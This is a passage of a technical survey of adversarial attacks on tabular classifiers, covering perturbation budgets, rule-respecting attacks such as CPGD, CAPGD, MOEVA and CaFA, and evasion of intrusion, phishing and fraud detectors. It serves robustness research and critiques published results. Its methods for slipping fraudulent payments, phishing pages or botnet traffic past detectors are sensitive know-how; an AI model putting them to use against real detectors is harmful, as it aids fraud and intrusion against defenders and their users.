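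A budget that looks small in scaled units can still allow an absurd change in bytes. If the standard deviation is 20,000 bytes, a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 6,000 bytes in either direction, which can take a 500-byte flow to 6,500 bytes or to an impossible −5,500. Clipping at zero removes the negative value, but the flow can still grow to 13 times its original size. The same budget can change a 100,000-byte flow by only 6%.

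Taking logarithms before standardising turns the budget into a multiplying factor. A common version replaces a positive value x by ln(1 + x), where the added 1 keeps zeros defined. If these logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, a budget of 0.3 multiplies or divides 1 + x by exp(0.3 × 2), or 1.82:

| Original flow | 0.3 standard deviations of the raw counts | 0.3 standard deviations of the logarithms |
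|---|---|---|
| 500 bytes | −5,500 to 6,500 | 274 to 912 |
| 100,000 bytes | 94,000 to 106,000 | about 54,900 to 182,200 |

The log scale is much stricter for the small flow and much looser for the large one.

Few studies convert their budgets back to raw units. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, does so for network flows. The study applies a signed logarithm, which also handles negative values, and then standardises. A step of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where σ is the column's standard deviation on the log scale. Across the 42 columns that the attacker may change, the factors are:

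| ε | Median factor | Range for the middle half of columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.18 | not given |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 to 13 |

Zaro considers budgets up to ε = 0.2 plausible for an attacker who controls packet size and timing, because a typical value at most roughly doubles. But even at 0.2, values in a quarter of the columns can grow more than 2.8-fold, so the median alone understates how much some columns can change. The neural detectors withstood most attacks at 0.2 but far fewer at 0.5, which the study includes only as a stress test.

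The log scale also allows impossible values. The median factors imply a σ of about 3.2. In a column with that σ, a downward step at ε = 0.5 would take a count of one packet to about −1.5 packets. Zaro therefore clips every value to the range seen in training and rounds the whole-number columns.

### Distances meant to escape notice

Rescaling puts columns on a common scale, but a change of a tenth of a standard deviation in age may not matter as much as the same change in income. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the size of a change across columns. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier attacks on tables. Four limit the number of changed columns, two use l∞ or l2, two weight the columns by importance, and one measures the cost of changes in money.

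Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, proposed one of the importance-weighted distances. They imagine a bank customer who lies on a loan application that an expert may read. The expert will check the income carefully and hardly look at the number of pets, so the customer should lie about the pets. The distance is

d(δ) = ‖δ ⊙ v‖,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and vᵢ is the importance of column i. If income has a weight of 0.8 and pets a weight of 0.1, a scaled change of 0.1 in income counts as much as a change of 0.8 in pets. With the l2 norm, a limit on this distance is another ellipsoid, longest along the columns that the expert ignores.

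The LowProFool attack has no fixed ε. It minimises the loss for the desired label plus a penalty proportional to the weighted distance, and clips each column to its observed range. On a German credit dataset it succeeded on 94% of rows, while DeepFool, which looks for the shortest l2 change, succeeded on all of them. On average, LowProFool's changes were larger in unweighted l2 distance (0.34 against 0.21) but about half as large in weighted distance (0.039 against 0.076). These averages cover only successful attacks, which favours LowProFool a little if the rows it failed on were the hard ones.

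The argument is weaker where it relies on expert judgment, because no loan officer took part in the experiment. The weights are the absolute correlations between each column and the label, which Ballet and colleagues say they chose for simplicity and for their potential to imitate an expert's intuition. A column with almost no correlation can move across its whole range while adding almost nothing to the weighted size of the perturbation, but a loan officer might well notice an implausible value in that column, such as forty pets.

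They also conclude that FGSM is unsuccessful on tables, because it fooled their networks on between 0% and 59% of rows, but that result is probably due to their set-up. He and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD did better than DeepFool on two of their three datasets with mixed column types, even though their PGD used the short step size ε/T.

He and colleagues score how noticeable an attack is with four measures, all of which are better when lower:

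| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Proximity | the distance between the original and altered rows in an ordinary norm |
| Sparsity | the number of columns changed |
| Deviation | a distance that takes account of how columns vary together |
| Sensitivity | the sum of the changes, each divided by the column's standard deviation |

A sign step changes every column that has a non-zero slope, so FGSM and PGD do badly on sparsity however small ε is. Sensitivity penalises changes to columns whose values normally vary little. In the earlier example, a change of 1% of the range is 20,000 bytes, which is one standard deviation, but in a column spread evenly over its range the same change is about 0.03 standard deviations.

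Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where V is the columns' covariance matrix. Suppose packets and bytes, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.3 gives a distance of 0.31. Raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 gives 1.34, because flows with more packets rarely have fewer bytes. Under an l∞ or l2 budget, the two changes are the same size.

The benchmark also reports how many altered rows are outliers by this measure, but the calculation looks wrong. The threshold is meant for distances from the centre of the data, whereas the formula measures distance from the original row. A row that was already an outlier would therefore count as normal if the attack moved it only slightly.

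*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) also compared five attacks on four such measures. It found FGSM and PGD more noticeable overall than the three attacks that search for small changes, which included LowProFool and DeepFool. LowProFool was the worst of those three, although it was the only one of the five designed for tables. On the sensitivity measure it did about as badly as FGSM and PGD, so an attack that is hard to notice by its own definition can evidently be easy to notice by another.

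Ben-Tov and colleagues limit the effort within each numeric column by capping its change at 1/30 of the column's range, and they scale the step size by the same range. An income column that runs from 0 to €300,000 can change by up to €10,000. They then reduce the number of columns changed, so the attacker needs fewer different kinds of effort. In their experiments, successful attacks that also obeyed the data's rules changed 15% to 30% of the columns on average.

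### A budget in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose that ε should be the amount the attacker can spend, and they reject imperceptibility as the criterion. They ask whether raising a fraudulent payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is. Neither question has a clear answer, and a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector benefits even if the change was large.

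Each column gets a price, which may differ for raising and lowering the value, and the total cost is the sum over the columns:

c(x, x′) = Σ (price of raising i × increase in i + price of lowering i × decrease in i).

The allowed set is a weighted l1 ball that extends further along columns that are cheaper to change. It is asymmetric if increasing a value and decreasing it have different prices. When the prices are equal, the projection is the soft threshold described earlier, except that each column shrinks by λ times its price, so among changes of equal size, the most expensive reach zero first. For a categorical column, the method uses the price of the cheapest switch, which keeps the set convex but allows some changes that exceed the attacker's budget.

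A limit on the summed cost of changes accounts for a budget shared across columns, which separate column limits miss. Suppose a bot operator with $10 can buy older accounts at $2 per year of age and likes at $1 per hundred. The operator can buy five years, a thousand likes, or half of each. An l∞ box with limits of five years and a thousand likes would allow both at once, for $20. With 20 priced columns, a box built this way would allow changes costing twenty times the budget.

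The budget can also vary from row to row. If a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and the attacker wants at least $500 in profit, the attacker can spend up to $1,500. For a $600 fraud, the limit is $100. A single ε for the whole table would be too small for the valuable attacks or too large for the less valuable ones.

Kireev and colleagues compared PGD under this budget with a greedy search that changes one column at a time, picking the change that most improves the model's score per dollar. Against a neural fraud detector, the greedy search succeeded more often and more cheaply than PGD at every budget. The test was hard for a gradient method because all three columns the attacker could change were categorical: card type, email domain and device.

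Prices are hard to obtain, and Ben-Tov and colleagues object that someone has to set them by hand for each new dataset. Kireev and colleagues had already argued that a defender needs only a lower bound on each price, because a model that withstands an attacker who pays low prices also withstands one who pays higher prices.

### Why there is a limit at all

These proposals disagree partly because the budget serves a different purpose in each. Ballet and colleagues intend it to keep changes from being noticed, Kireev and colleagues intend it to reflect the attacker's expenses, and Ben-Tov and colleagues intend it to do both. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' trials on real phishing pages, a small budget meant altering a few characters of a web address, while a drastic change could have required buying a new domain. The cheaper change was also less noticeable there, but an obvious change can also be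 free, as when a fraudster switches between two phones they already own.

On images, epsilon must also be small enough to preserve the true label, since a large enough change turns a 3 into a 7. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that the altered row be feasible and affordable. This makes sense for fraud, because a payment made with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever the amount. It makes less sense for the wine-quality data in He and colleagues' benchmark, because a large enough change in acidity makes the wine worse, and a model that lowers its rating is then correct. For loan applications, it depends on whether the applicant's circumstances have changed. An applicant who lies about having a higher income is as risky as before, but one who gets a raise may deserve the loan.

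A money budget therefore seems the best choice when the label depends on what someone did, provided the defender can estimate the prices. The budget can also account for the risk of detection. If an attack has a 10% chance of detection and detection costs the attacker $1,000, the expected loss of $100 is subtracted from the attacker's gain. When the label depends on the measurements themselves, the budget must be small enough to keep the label correct, and neither prices nor what an expert would notice can determine that limit.

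### When ε is not a radius

In some studies ε does not define a ball. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, move each malicious network flow x part of the way towards μ, the average harmless flow:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ.

After altering the flows, Atif and Ali restore the fixed columns, round the counts and remove negative values. At ε = 1 every flow arrives at the same point, and at ε = 0.2 each has gone a fifth of the way there, so unusual flows move much further than typical ones. The 15,000 altered flows contained 8,350 distinct rows for every ε up to 0.5 but only one at ε = 1, so they draw no conclusions from ε = 1.

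A tree-based detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell to 0.62 at ε = 0.2 and recovered to 0.82 at ε = 0.4. This recovery would be a sign of a weak attack if the method were PGD, but interpolation uses no search and no gradient. It tests one new row per flow at each ε, so a detector may well miss the nearer row and catch the farther one.

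Both Atif and Ali and Zaro test intrusion detectors at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, but the numbers have nothing in common except the symbol. The table shows what ε = 0.2 would do to a 500-byte flow if byte counts ran from 0 to 2 million with a standard deviation of 20,000, their logarithms had a standard deviation of 2, and the average harmless flow had 4,000 bytes:

| Meaning of ε = 0.2 | Possible new values, in bytes |
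|---|---|
| Share of the observed range | 0 to 400,500 |
| Standard deviations of the raw counts | 0 to 4,500 |
| Standard deviations of the logarithms | 335 to 746 |
| Fraction of the way to the average harmless flow | 1,200 only |

The largest increase under the first definition is more than 1,600 times the largest under the third.

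## Keeping altered table rows valid

A row can stay within any of these budgets and still describe something impossible, such as a loan with a term of 39.3 months. An attack on a table therefore has to find a row that lies inside the epsilon ball, fools the model and satisfies the rules that real loans or network connections follow.

### Four kinds of rule

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, sort the rules into four kinds, and each changes the PGD loop in a different place:

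| Kind of rule | Example | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed column | the lender sets the interest rate | sets the column's slope to zero before the step |
| Bounds | no loan exceeds the largest one in the data | clips the value |
| Type | the number of accounts is whole; a home is owned or not | rounds the number, or picks one category |
| Relation | open accounts cannot exceed total accounts | subtracts a penalty from the loss, or recomputes a column |

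Fixed columns and bounds fit easily into PGD. Setting a column's slope to zero keeps it from moving, and bounds work like the valid range of a pixel. An l2 attack needs to zero the slopes of fixed columns before it rescales the gradient to length one. The attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) zeroes them afterwards, so if those columns account for half of the gradient's squared length, the step is 29% shorter than intended.

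Column types cause more trouble, because PGD relies on small steps and a category has no values in between. Relations between columns are the hardest to preserve. One way to enforce them is to add a penalty that lowers the loss that PGD tries to increase whenever a row breaks a rule, so the gradient leads back towards valid rows. Another is repair, which recomputes one column from the others, but this only works for rules that give a column's exact value. "At most" and "at least" rules don't determine which column should change or by how much.

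### One loan through one step

The monthly instalment on a fixed-rate loan follows from the other terms:

instalment = amount × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ),

where r is the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. A loan of €12,000 at 1% a month over 36 months costs €398.57 a month.

Suppose an attacker has an l∞ budget of 0.3 standard deviations and, to keep the example short, uses all of it in a single step. The table shows an invented row before the step, after it, and after rounding and repair, with the standard deviations in brackets.

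| Column | Original | Sign of slope | After the step | After rounding and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest rate, fixed | 12% | + | 12% | 12% |
| Loan amount (€9,000) | €12,000 | + | €14,700 | €14,700 |
| Term, 36 or 60 months (11) | 36 | + | 39.3 | 36 |
| Monthly instalment (€260) | €398.57 | − | €320.57 | €488.25 |
| Open accounts (5) | 7 | + | 8.5 | 8 |
| Total accounts (12) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

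The step raised the loan amount and lowered the instalment, which is impossible at a fixed rate and term. Recomputing the instalment to repair the row gives €488.25, which is 0.345 standard deviations above the original and puts the row outside the ball. Clipping the instalment back to its limit of €476.57 would break the formula again. The largest loan that satisfies both the formula and the budget is about €14,350.

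Repair can also make an attack lower the loss. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation increase in loan amount and falls by 1 for each standard deviation increase in instalment. In these two columns, the step raised the loss by 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. After repair, the change from the starting loss is 0.15 − 0.345 = −0.195. Lowering the loan amount until the instalment reached its limit would have raised the loss by 0.17.

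The attacker chose the wrong direction because the gradient was computed as if the two columns were independent. At this rate and term, raising the loan amount by one standard deviation raises the instalment by 1.15 standard deviations. The true slope for the amount is therefore 0.5 − 1.15 = −0.65. An attacker can get this slope by computing the instalment from the formula before passing the row to the model, so that backpropagation runs through the formula too.

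Rounding can also undo the attack's progress. The 2023 attack by Simonetto and colleagues rounds values in whole-number columns towards the original value, so that rounding cannot push them past a bound. Here, 8.5 accounts becomes 8. With a step of 0.1 standard deviations, the attack would move from 7 accounts to 7.5, round back to 7, and do the same on every later step. An attack can avoid this by keeping an unrounded copy of the row for the search and rounding only the copy that the model receives.

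The row in the last column is still invalid, because the customer has eight open accounts but only seven accounts in total. Repair doesn't correct this, because the 2023 attack repairs only rules that set one column equal to a formula. Its designers say they limited repair this way because of the risk of circular corrections. Only the penalty can fix the account counts, on a later step.

Researchers also have to decide how to count rows that end up invalid or outside the ball. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts an attack as successful only if the finished row obeys every rule, stays within ε and gets a wrong label. If the attack produces an invalid row, the model is counted as correct. This makes sense for a system that checks incoming rows and rejects impossible ones. But a robust accuracy of 95% can then come from a model that resists the attack or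 from an attack that cannot produce valid rows.

### Turning rules into penalties

Constrained PGD, or CPGD, is the gradient attack from the 2021 paper. It maximises

L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ),

where ωᵢ is one of the rules and the penalty is zero when the row obeys it. A short table of translations covers most rules, including combinations:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | the larger of 0 and a − b |
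| a < b | the same, with a tiny constant added to a − b |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several values | the distance from a to the nearest of them |
| both of two rules | the sum of their penalties |
| either of two rules | the smaller of their penalties |

Simonetto and colleagues give an example from credit scoring, where a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months and open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. Before rounding, the invented loan had a term of 39.3 months and 8.5 open accounts, but only 7 accounts in total. Its penalty is 4.8, the sum of 3.3 for the months above 36 and 1.5 for the excess open accounts.

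This sum combines months and accounts, so the units matter again. The penalty for a wrong instalment has a slope of 1 per euro, or 260 per standard deviation, while the penalty for too many open accounts has a slope of 5 per standard deviation. If the attacker computes penalties on raw values, an l2 step would change almost only the instalment.

A penalty based on an absolute difference has the same slope until the rule holds exactly, so a fixed step will usually jump back and forth over that point and leave the row slightly invalid. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't help, because it doesn't make the steps any smaller. If the weight is too low, breaking the rule can raise the model's loss faster than it raises the penalty, and the attack then gains by breaking it.

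### How far CPGD could travel

CPGD shrinks its step on a fixed schedule. At step k, counting from zero, the size is

ηₖ = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k/⌊K/7⌋⌋),

where K is the number of steps and the brackets round down. With K = 1,000, for example, the schedule takes 142 steps of 0.1ε, 142 of 0.01ε and so on, for a total of about 15.8ε.

The 2024 comparison used ten steps, so K = 10 and ⌊K/7⌋ = 1, which means the step shrinks tenfold every time, from 0.1ε to 0.01ε to 0.001ε and so on. The ten steps add up to 0.111ε. If each gradient has length one, as in the 2023 description, an attack with an l2 budget of 0.5 can move only about 0.056 from the original row, not counting any movement from repair. The network studies that used ten steps of 0.01 have the same fault, but it is more severe here.

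The 2023 results suggest that CPGD can do much better. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, under CPGD and its adaptive successor, CAPGD, from the 2023 and 2024 papers. RLN, VIME and TabTransformer are neural networks designed for tabular data.

| Data and network | CPGD, 2023 | CPGD, 2024 | CAPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 21.8 | 91.9 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
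| Phishing addresses, RLN | 21.7 | 92.8 | 26.6 | 12.6 |
| Credit, RLN | 1.9 | 68.3 | 26.5 | 0.2 |
| Credit, VIME | 13.7 | 67.0 | 36.9 | 2.6 |

CPGD was the stronger attack in three of these four rows in 2023, but it did almost nothing in 2024. Both papers give the same budget, number of steps and schedule setting. On the phishing data they also report the same accuracy without an attack and the same results for a third attack, so the networks were probably the same. The 2023 program may have taken longer steps than the paper describes. Whatever the cause, the 2024 gap between CPGD and CAPGD is weak evidence about penalties as a method.

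### CAPGD and the evolutionary search

CAPGD keeps CPGD's penalties but uses Auto-PGD's adaptive step and momentum. After each step it projects the row onto the ball and then repairs it. The repaired row may lie outside the ball, and the next projection brings it back. In the 2024 version, CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random point in the ball.

In a table, the original row satisfies every rule, but a random starting point usually breaks many of them, so the attack must then also return to valid rows.

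Simonetto and colleagues removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. These are some of the robust accuracies, in per cent:

| Data and network | Full CAPGD | No repair | No original start | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Credit, TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
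| Credit, TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

The adaptive step mattered most on the phishing and intensive-care data. Repair made a clear difference only on the credit data. It has nothing to recompute in the phishing data, where the rules are either inequalities, such as a host name being no longer than the full address, or if-then rules, such as an address with "http" needing a slash.

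CAPGD is the first stage of a combined attack called CAA. If CAPGD fails on a row, CAA tries MOEVA, an evolutionary search from the 2021 paper that uses the model's output probabilities but no gradients. MOEVA keeps a population of 200 altered copies of the row. In each of 100 generations, it creates 100 new copies by combining and mutating existing ones, then keeps the best 200 overall. It scores copies on how badly they break the rules, the probability the model gives the correct label, and how far they are from the original.

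The 2024 experiments covered five networks and four datasets, with an l2 budget of 0.5 throughout:

| Dataset | Task | Columns | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | detect phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | predict whether a borrower will default | 28 | 10, of which 7 non-linear |
| WiDS | predict survival in intensive care | 186 | 30 |
| CTU | detect traffic from botnets, networks of hijacked computers | 756 | 360 |

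The attacks targeted only rows from the class that matters most in practice, such as phishing addresses and botnet traffic, so the figures below are the percentage of those rows classified correctly.

| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| URL, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
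| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| CTU, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the first three datasets, CAPGD was often stronger than MOEVA, the evolutionary search, and always much faster. Attacking the TabTransformer on URL took CAPGD 1 second and MOEVA 75 seconds. CAA took 17 seconds, because few rows were left for its slow MOEVA stage. But CAPGD and MOEVA could not replace each other, because over all the experiments only CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows and only MOEVA on 953.

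CAA's results at larger budgets show that it still misses valid adversarial rows. On LCLD, the TabTransformer's robust accuracy fell to 2.2% at ε = 1 but rose to 7.1% at ε = 5. For STG it rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. Simonetto and colleagues warn that bounds and relations can contradict each other at large budgets. For example, an attack might raise a loan to the largest amount in the data, at a rate and term where the formula requires an instalment above the data's maximum, so that no instalment satisfies both rules.

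### Why the gradient fails on botnet traffic

CAPGD produced no valid adversarial rows on CTU against any of the five networks, even with more steps. This does not show that the networks are robust, since MOEVA fooled TabNet on every row within the same budget. With 1,000 generations instead of 100, MOEVA also reduced the robust accuracy of VIME and RLN to zero, but not that of TabTransformer or STG.

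Simonetto and colleagues report that CAPGD becomes less effective when there are more rules and when each rule involves more columns. One reason is that a row has to obey every rule. If an altered row had a 99% chance of obeying each rule, independently of the others, it would obey all 14 rules on URL 87% of the time but all 360 on CTU less than 3% of the time. Real rules overlap, so these figures are only a rough guide.

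Penalties can also cancel each other. Suppose column b must be at least a and at most c, and a step leaves a = 5, b = 4 and c = 3. One penalty pushes b up and the other pushes it down, both with a slope of 1, so b does not move. The row can become valid only if a falls or c rises, and the model's own gradient or other rules may push those columns the other way. With 360 rules, such conflicts are likely to be common.

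Rounding may add to the problem. The attacker can change 432 of the 756 columns on CTU. If each column is scaled to its range, an l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all 432 lets each one move by only 0.024 of its range. A count that runs from 0 to 40 would move by less than one and could round back to its original value. An l2 gradient step usually spreads its changes over many columns, while an evolutionary search can change a few columns by whole units and test each result.

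The published figures don't distinguish invalid rows from correctly classified ones, so they can't separate these explanations. Reporting how many of CAPGD's rows fooled the model before the validity check would show whether the search failed because its rows broke the rules or because they didn't fool the model.

### Mining the rules from the data

Simonetto and colleagues' approach requires hand-written rules. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, finds relations automatically in a sample of real rows. It attacks the model without using these relations, limiting each numeric change to 1/30 of the column's range, and then corrects the result to satisfy them.

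The gradient stage, TabPGD, works as follows:

1. Start at a random row in the ball that respects the column types.
2. Move each numeric column by α times its range, following the sign of its slope.
3. Round the whole-number columns.
4. For each categorical column, add the new slopes to a running total and choose the category with the highest total.
5. Clip the row to its bounds and to the ball, and stop if the model gives a wrong label.

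The running total lets a category change after many small gradients in its favour, even if no single step was large enough to change it. The budget covers only numeric columns, so a category can change at any time. An outer loop limits how many columns change by repeating the attack for up to 30 rounds, each time freezing the column whose change contributes least to the loss.

TabPGD takes 100 steps of ε/100, so it can move a numeric value by at most ε in total. With a uniform random start, half of the values begin too far from a given edge of the ball to reach it. Whole-number columns have a bigger problem if the program rounds to the nearest whole number at every step, as the paper describes. Each step is 1/3,000 of a column's range, so an age in a column that runs from 17 to 90 would move by 0.024 years and be rounded straight back. The age would keep its random starting value throughout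 the run unless the program stores unrounded values.

The mined relations are denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold at once. Each compares the altered row with a real one. For example, a web page on which all links are empty cannot also have links to other sites. If some page in the data has 100% empty links and 0% external links, a denial constraint can forbid any row with at least as high a percentage of empty links and a higher percentage of external links. The mining program accepts a constraint even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, because real data contain errors.

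Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of constraints by two measures. Completeness is the share of real test rows that obey every constraint in the set. To measure soundness, they take test rows that obey the mined constraints, deliberately break a rule they know to be true, and count how often the mined constraints detect it. On a dataset of bank customers, they compared denial constraints with constraints from an older learning algorithm by Leslie Valiant:

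| Constraint set | Number of constraints | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

Even the chosen set rejects about one real customer in nine and misses a quarter of the deliberate violations. The known rules were also few and simple. For example, one rule says that a student must be single and at most 35 years old, and 99.8% of the real rows obey it.

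After TabPGD, a logic solver changes the row to satisfy the mined constraints. The program frees some columns, starting with those that appear in the fewest constraints, and holds the others at their attacked values. It searches for the smallest number of free columns, up to half the columns, that allows a solution, because changing few columns helps preserve the model's error. The researchers call this step projection, but unlike projection onto a ball, it need not return the nearest valid point.

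The feasible success rate is the share of altered rows that both fool the model and obey the constraints. By this measure, CaFA beat the other attacks on all three datasets tested, and on both a standard network and TabNet. However, the version of CPGD in this comparison used a step of 1 and an ε of 100 for every column, regardless of the column's range. Part of CaFA's lead therefore probably comes from scaling the step to each column, not from the mined constraints.

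They also tried to build the altered rows as real web pages. Starting from 11 phishing pages that their network had detected, they edited the addresses and page code by hand to match the attack's output. About 55% of the pages then evaded the network. But adding the mined constraints did not improve on an attack that changed few columns, because the constraints missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of links.

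### Do the rules themselves protect a model?

If most inputs that fool a model are impossible, the rules might make the model robust without special training. Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues argued this in earlier work. They mined rules with Valiant's algorithm, attacked a phishing detector, and produced rows that were both valid and misclassified at most 60.0% of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of rules and dataset. In the table, "before correction" refers to attacks without access to the rules.

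| Attack | Valid and misclassified, before correction | Valid and misclassified, full attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |
| PGD, with tuned settings | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| Sheatsley and colleagues' PGD, as rebuilt by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 2.8% | 32.4% |
| Sheatsley and colleagues' PGD, as originally reported | not given | 60.0% |

Sheatsley and colleagues' other attack, which tries to change few columns, also reached 60.0% in their own report. CaFA reached 87.6%, so much of the apparent protection came from weak attacks. Even ordinary PGD beat the earlier figure once its settings were tuned and a solver corrected its output. However, the rebuilt PGD scored well below the original result, so the two groups' set-ups probably differed in ways that affect the comparison.

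A perfect attacker can never do better with the rules than without them, because the valid rows in the ball are a subset of all the rows in it. How much the rules help the defender is disputed and depends on how strict they are. Valiant's rules detected only 7.9% of deliberate violations on the bank data. If they are equally loose on the phishing data, they forbid few of the rows an attacker would want to use, and an 87.6% success rate is weak evidence about stricter rules.

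The evidence is mixed on whether stricter rules protect networks. The credit data has non-linear relations, yet CAA reduced several networks' robust accuracy to almost zero. On CTU, which has 360 relations, two networks withstood every attack, but a longer evolutionary search succeeded against three others. A defender can't assume that the rules provide protection just because a gradient attack fails to satisfy them.

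### Refining rows with a diffusion model

Penalties often leave rules slightly broken, and a solver corrects the row only after the attack has finished. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) proposes CARDIFF, which corrects the row at intervals during the attack. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from data step by step. Because the network learned from real rows, it tends to move an unusual row towards more typical ones.

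The attack alternates between a few PGD steps and a few denoising steps. After each denoising step, it also moves the row in the direction that most reduces the total violation,

Φ(x) = Σ cᵢ(x)²,

where cᵢ measures how far the row is from satisfying relation i. The size of this move depends on how well it agrees with the denoising direction. If both point the same way, the correction is larger.

Dogoulis and colleagues tested CARDIFF on credit data with six relations:

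| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fooled the model more often than PGD did and came much closer to obeying the rules. Its average violation was still 1.8, however, and the 2024 evaluation would reject any row that breaks a rule. The average also doesn't show how many rows are fully valid, and a few rows with large errors can dominate it because Φ squares the violations. The robust accuracies probably count invalid rows as successful attacks, since PGD ignores the relations and still brought accuracy down to 46.6%, so they are not comparable with the earlier results for CAA.

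CAPGD's violation score of 157.8 is surprising because the attack recomputes columns at every step. This repair exactly satisfies any relation that defines a column by a formula, so either the other relations account for the whole violation or the test ran CAPGD without effective repair.

The method also needs rules with usable gradients. Dogoulis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't enforce if-then rules or other abrupt conditions unless they are smoothed first, and smoothing introduces new errors. Whole-number counts and loan terms, which must be either 36 or 60 months, would still have to be rounded afterwards, and rounding the term can make the instalment wrong again.

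## Attacks on network-flow records, including tree-based detectors

Many network intrusion detectors work from flow records rather than the packets themselves. A program such as CICFlowMeter creates each record by summarising the packets of one connection in a single row. Most of the columns are counts, totals or averages over the same packets, so they can't vary independently, and some columns describe packets that the attacker did not send.

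### Which columns the sender controls

The host that opens a connection sends packets in the forward direction, and the other host's replies travel in the backward direction. The table shows an invented flow before and after the sender doubles its own bytes:

| Column | What determines it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward packets | sender | 10 | 10 |
| Forward bytes | sender | 1,200 | 2,400 |
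| Backward packets | other host | 8 | 8 |
| Backward bytes | other host | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Duration | both hosts | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Protocol | type of connection | TCP | TCP |
| Bytes per second | formula | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Average packet size | formula | 533 bytes | 600 bytes |

The last two columns follow from the others:

bytes per second = (forward bytes + backward bytes) / duration

average packet size = (forward bytes + backward bytes) / (forward packets + backward packets).

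An attack on flow records has to distinguish between columns it may change, columns it must recompute and columns it must leave unchanged. Researchers classify the columns differently. Zaro lets the attack change 42 of 82 columns, including the sizes, counts and timing of forward packets and some totals and rates for the whole flow. The replies, the protocol, the TCP control flags and the initial window sizes stay fixed. Some of the 42 columns, such as bytes per second, depend partly on the replies, but Zaro accepts this because a shorter list could only weaken the attack and raise the detection rates.

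*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attack change only five columns: the packets and bytes in each direction and the duration. The program then recomputes eight rates, averages and ratios, and leaves everything else fixed. The list of changeable columns is much shorter than Zaro's, but it includes the backward packets and bytes, which a sender can influence only through the other host's response. The program also leaves the average gap between packets unchanged when the duration changes, although the gaps have to add up to the duration. After recomputing, it projects the row onto an l2 ball, which can make the recomputed values stop matching their formulas.

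The attack uses PGD runs from several random starts to build a single perturbation, which it adds to every malicious flow. On columns scaled to the 0–1 range, it made a neural detector miss about 20% of malicious flows at ε = 0.04 and 72% at ε = 0.09. A detector can evidently depend heavily on a few columns. It is less clear how far a real sender could exploit this, since two of the five columns belong to the other host.

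A defender can also use such a list to remove every column the attacker can reach. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tried this on language models trained to classify flows. The models output a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. When only the columns that the attacker sets directly were removed, the sets contained the correct label 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points less often under attack, because the attacker could still affect the derived columns.

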